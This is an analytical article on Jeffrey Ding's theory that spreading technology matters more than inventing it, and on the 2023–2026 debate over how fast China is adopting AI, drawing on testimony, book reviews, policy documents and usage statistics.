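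Speed matters for diffusion capacity, and a country can spread a technology quickly from a low starting point. According to WIPO, the number of robots in China grew by 31.5% a year from 2012 to 2022, or about 15-fold over the decade. American engineers invented the industrial robot, and General Motors began using the first one in 1961. China started decades later and now installs almost nine times as many each year as the United States. Japan similarly overtook the Soviet Union in continuous casting.

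## Reception and the dispute over China's adoption of AI, 2023 to 2026

### Advice to Congress

In February 2023, before the journal had published his paper, Ding presented his argument to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and made three recommendations. He told the commission to "keep calm" about Chinese technology, because he expected the American lead to last and thought leaving policy alone was sometimes defensible. He wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, its technical adviser from 1972 to 1995, to get more balanced estimates of Chinese strength. He also asked for more investment in diffusion, through community colleges that train AI workers and technology centres and field advisers that help small businesses adopt AI.

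That September, Ding made the same recommendations to the Senate intelligence committee and added that regulating AI in the United States would not let China race ahead. He also quoted an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, in which they put China "years, not months" behind in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. That estimate looked wrong by 2024, when, as Ding himself reported, some Chinese models were beating their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks.

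The mistake was about innovation, so it does not count against his theory of diffusion. But it means his reassurance to the senators rested partly on a lead in innovation, which he says matters less than diffusion. He also told them that Chinese firms faced an "implementation gap", because language models were not yet cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses to use. Most of the later dispute is about whether that gap still exists.

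In the ChinaFile interview, Ding told Costigan that the American consensus greatly overstates China's capability. His example was a finding by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, that China led the United States in 37 of 44 technologies. Ding objected that the institute had looked only at innovation. This objection is sound, since the institute ranked countries by their highly cited research papers. He also doubted the result even as a measure of innovation, but gave no reasons.

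Ding also suspected that some American officials agreed with him but thought they had to exaggerate China's strength to win support for their policies. In his 2024 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he suggested that the United States should worry less about China overtaking it and more about China as a "peaking power", a country facing a long economic slowdown.

### Why China might be slow to spread AI

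Ding gives the fullest explanation of the deficit in his 2024 essay *China's AI Implementation Gap*. He blames much of it on government controls. Data rules and internet censorship make it hard for small Chinese firms to use foreign cloud services, and large state-owned firms have hesitated to hand their data to outside providers. Many firms will get AI through the cloud, so slow cloud adoption would slow AI adoption too.

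Censorship also affects language models directly, because a model that will write about anything may produce forbidden political content. In April 2023 Chinese regulators proposed requiring developers to verify that their training data was true, which is close to impossible for text collected from the internet. The government later relaxed some of these rules.

Ding's other main explanation is a shortage of skilled people. China produces more science and engineering graduates than the United States but has less than half as many people working in AI. To compare the quality of training, Ding counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. He found 159 in the United States and 29 in China.

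That is a strange test of ordinary training, because it counts research papers, which Ding elsewhere treats as a sign of innovation. A college can teach students to adapt an existing model without publishing anything at a top conference.

Ding acknowledges that the implementation gap is not unique to China. In an April 2024 survey he cites, only 7% of American respondents and 1% of Japanese respondents used ChatGPT every day. To show that China had a deficit in AI, he needed a comparison with the United States, but he had little data on AI itself and relied mostly on older figures for cloud computing, robots and internet access.

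### The book and its reviewers

The article covers technology of every kind, but in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* Ding narrows the argument to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing. These keep improving, have uses in most industries, and depend on further inventions for their full effect. Electricity, for example, raised productivity partly because factory owners reorganised their plants around it.

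The book also attributes successful diffusion to what Ding calls "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce a wide base of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. His main American example also changes, from chemical engineering to machine tools and interchangeable parts. The new example fits the dates better, because American manufacturers were already spreading those methods before the United States overtook Britain.

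Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in *Asia Policy*. Several of their objections also apply to the article, which they did not review.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, thought the theory explained the past persuasively but was of little use for the future. He argued that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that the gains take decades, longer than politicians plan for. Ding replied that researchers can identify likely candidates early, for instance by counting the fields whose patents mention a technology. He added that leaders can at least use a theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would broaden America's pool of AI engineers.

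This is a reasonable answer about identifying technologies, and few people now doubt that AI is a candidate. The delay is a bigger problem, because it may be many years before anyone can judge from growth figures whether Ding was right about China and AI.

Drezner also complained that the book left out politics. Ding accepted that this needs more research. As a starting point, he said that diffusion helps many scattered businesses a little, while support for a leading industry helps a small group a lot. He suggested that decentralised governments might therefore be better at policies with widely spread benefits.

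Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, wanted Ding to specify in advance which institutions spread technology well, instead of inferring it from the outcome. Ding conceded that he had not. He said that these institutions have ranged from evening lectures at British mechanics' institutes to American computer science degrees, but have all served to broaden engineering knowledge. But if any institution can qualify once the technology has spread, the theory is hard to disprove. This matters for China because its institutions look very different from American ones.

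David Kang of the University of Southern California gave two other reasons why Japan failed to overtake the United States. Its population was far smaller and, more important in his view, the country had grown complacent and put off economic reforms. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match total American output. Ding did not address Kang's point about complacency, but he replied to the one about population that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He said Japan in the early 1990s reached about 85% of American output per person and 71% of total American output, while China's total output is now about 65% of the American level.

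Ding is right that size is not enough, but his two figures for Japan, 85% of American output per person and 71% of total American output, cannot have been calculated on the same basis. A country with half the American population and 85% of its output per person would have an economy a little over 40% as large. The 71% reflects an exchange rate at which the yen was very strong. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy is already larger than the American one, though its output per person is far lower than Japan's was. So China has further to go than Japan did in efficiency, but not in size.

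Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard University, asked what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure. Ding called the question fair but did not answer it in his reply.

### The case for Chinese diffusion

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard University make the strongest case against Ding in an April 2026 working paper, *China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy*. Ding told Costigan that the Chinese government is a bottleneck between universities and industry. Chen and Rithmire think the government is organising the spread of AI through the economy and prioritising factories and robots.

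Hao Chen describes how this works in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. The central government announces goals, and local governments turn them into their own programmes. State funds then invest in firms that apply AI, and large manufacturers agree to try the products in their factories. A big home market lets the suppliers grow quickly. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, which summarises the paper, China has more than 2,000 such government investment funds.

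The paper's main example is UBTECH, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoid robots. The city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan, about $28 million, to bring UBTECH into the local car industry's supply chain. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

This shows that a Chinese city can help a company build robots quickly, but it does not show that factories use them well. Chen said that humanoid robots' hands are still much less dexterous than human hands, and that UBTECH's robots need much more improvement. A thousand machines is very few compared with the roughly two million conventional industrial robots already working in China. The summary also cites UBTECH's 4,091 patent filings and its research spending, at 62.4% of revenue, but Ding would count both as signs of innovation rather than diffusion.

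Ding's argument applies less to this strategy than it may seem, because he measured how far China had spread earlier technologies, while Chen and Rithmire describe what its government is doing to spread AI. Both accounts could be right if the strategy is new and has yet to produce results.

American analysts have started paying attention to diffusion. In 2023 Ding complained to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that its annual report hardly mentioned the subject. *Two Loops*, a research paper from the commission in 2026, linked China's industrial strength to open AI models, which anyone can download and run. *Two Loops* argues that these models let Chinese firms deploy AI cheaply in factories, logistics and robotics.

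### "AI Plus" and the problem of jobs

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) gives the plan's targets as 70% adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In December 2025, Chongqing's city government set targets of more than 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national plan, and more than 80% by 2027. Chongqing's targets fit Chen's account of local governments taking up central goals.

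The targets may be easier to meet than they sound. Chongqing's apply to "new-generation" smart devices and AI agents, so people who replace an old phone with one that has AI built in could count toward them. Officials may also chase adoption targets the way Soviet factory managers chased output quotas. They have a reason to report that firms have AI, but much less reason to find out whether it made those firms more productive.

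Eight ministries and agencies followed with the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Chen says the opinions set detailed goals for individual production processes in industries from steel to textiles, which is closer to the kind of adoption Ding's theory concerns.

Automation can also put people out of work, and the Chinese government fears unrest. In 2025 a Chinese court ruled that replacing a worker with AI was not valid grounds for dismissal, and that an employer must first try renegotiation, retraining or another post. Chen and Rithmire had noted that official AI plans contained little about job losses. Chen suggested this was partly because the leading AI cities depend on migrant workers who are not registered as local residents, so officials there have little formal responsibility for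 them.

The central government broke that silence in October 2026. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the State Council's General Office told officials to carefully manage the scope, pace and intensity of AI use in labour-intensive industries. They are to give priority to dangerous jobs and sectors short of workers. Companies that deploy AI on a large scale should warn affected employees and help them move to new roles.

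These guidelines do not ban anything, and they also call for more AI training and cheaper AI for small firms. But if officials follow them closely, China will adopt AI more slowly in industries that employ many people. That would hold back productivity across the economy even if the most advanced factories automated quickly.

### How many people use AI

The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, put the number of people using generative AI in China at 602 million in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). That was 42.8% of the population, and up 142% in a year. By the end of June 2026 the number was above 700 million, more than half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

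The 42.8% is a share of China's whole population, including small children and the very old. It is therefore not directly comparable with an American survey, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in which 54.6% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. China's 602 million users of generative AI are 53.5% of its 1.125 billion internet users. That percentage is not on the same basis as the American one either, but it suggests that much of the apparent gap comes from differences in who is counted.

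Studies that measure AI use the same way in both countries disagree about the size of the gap. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Microsoft's November 2025 estimate that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the United States. It also cites a McKinsey survey from March 2025 in which use was almost equal, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America.

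Microsoft relies on data from its own products, so it probably misses many people who use Chinese apps on their phones. McKinsey surveys people in business, who are more likely than others to use AI. The Wire China (2026) adds that nobody can easily count the people who use modified copies of open models. When companies put AI into popular apps, counts can also be too high because they may include people who never sought it out. The United States may well still be ahead in the share of people who use AI, but these problems make the size of its lead very uncertain.

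Ding's theory depends more on how heavily people use AI than on how many have tried it. By that measure, the Chinese figures look modest. The data company QuestMobile estimated that the average user of dedicated AI apps spent 183 minutes on them in May 2026, or about six minutes a day, according to TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). In the official survey, 76% of users asked AI questions, but only 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). Without matching American figures, these numbers do not show that Chinese use is unusually light.

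### Use by businesses, and what they pay

Business use of AI is a better guide to productivity than the number of chatbot users. By the end of 2025, more than 30% of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). That share is large for a new technology but far below 70%. It excludes smaller manufacturers, which Ding expects to fall behind, and it may include firms that tried AI once in the design office as well as those that run a whole production line with it.

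Ding thinks willingness to pay is more revealing. In a June 2026 interview with the bank UBS, he said Chinese companies are less willing than American ones to pay for language models at scale. He considers this perhaps the most important reason Chinese AI labs invest so much less than American ones, more important than their having less money or their limited access to advanced chips. The Wire China also attributes China's low adoption to weak demand, and describes large technology companies giving away money to attract users.

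Low spending suggests that many firms do not yet find AI essential, but it understates use in China, where a company can download a capable open model and run it without a subscription.

### Productivity growth

Ding's theory is ultimately about productivity, and China's record on productivity is poor. In his 2024 essay he cites an estimate that China's total factor productivity grew by 2.8% a year in the decade before the global financial crisis and by 0.7% a year from 2009 to 2018. Figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, show it falling by 0.5% a year between 2010 and 2017. Kang had noted that, by a figure in Ding's own book, productivity accounted for 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007, a period that ended just before the slowdown.

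The slowdown in productivity growth fits Ding's theory, since a country with a diffusion deficit should have weak growth, but it is not strong evidence for the theory. Ding attributes the slowdown to wasteful spending on infrastructure, which is a different problem from slow adoption of technology. He also notes that productivity growth fell in other countries in the same period, and his theory is about whether China grows faster than its rivals. The estimates end before companies began using language models, so they cannot settle the dispute over China's adoption of AI.

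### Ding's position in 2026

In the UBS interview, Ding said that the United States has "a much larger margin to fail" than China and that he would be very surprised if China came to lead in spreading AI. He now readily grants that China has exceptional AI companies and universities, but he doubts whether their knowledge reaches ordinary firms, since China is still well behind in cloud computing and in digitizing basic business records. He also criticized US limits on foreign students and cuts to education, which he said could erode the country's advantage.

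Ding also gave a better answer to Seow's question about measurement. He would look at job advertisements for people with AI skills, and at how many tokens, the small units of text that language models process, each industry uses. In China, the recruitment platform Maimai carried almost nine times as many new AI-related job advertisements from January to July 2026 as in the same months of 2025. But many of these may be for jobs at AI developers, and Ding is more interested in hiring by firms that use AI.

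Ding would discount surveys that ask companies whether they use AI, because firms embellish their answers and interpret the question differently. This is a good reason to be sceptical of China's 30% figure, but it also applies to some of his own evidence. The GII's rating of links between universities and businesses, for example, comes from a survey of executives. The GII contains few such ratings, so his main result would probably hold without them. The GCI, which he used to confirm that result, relies much more heavily on executives' opinions.
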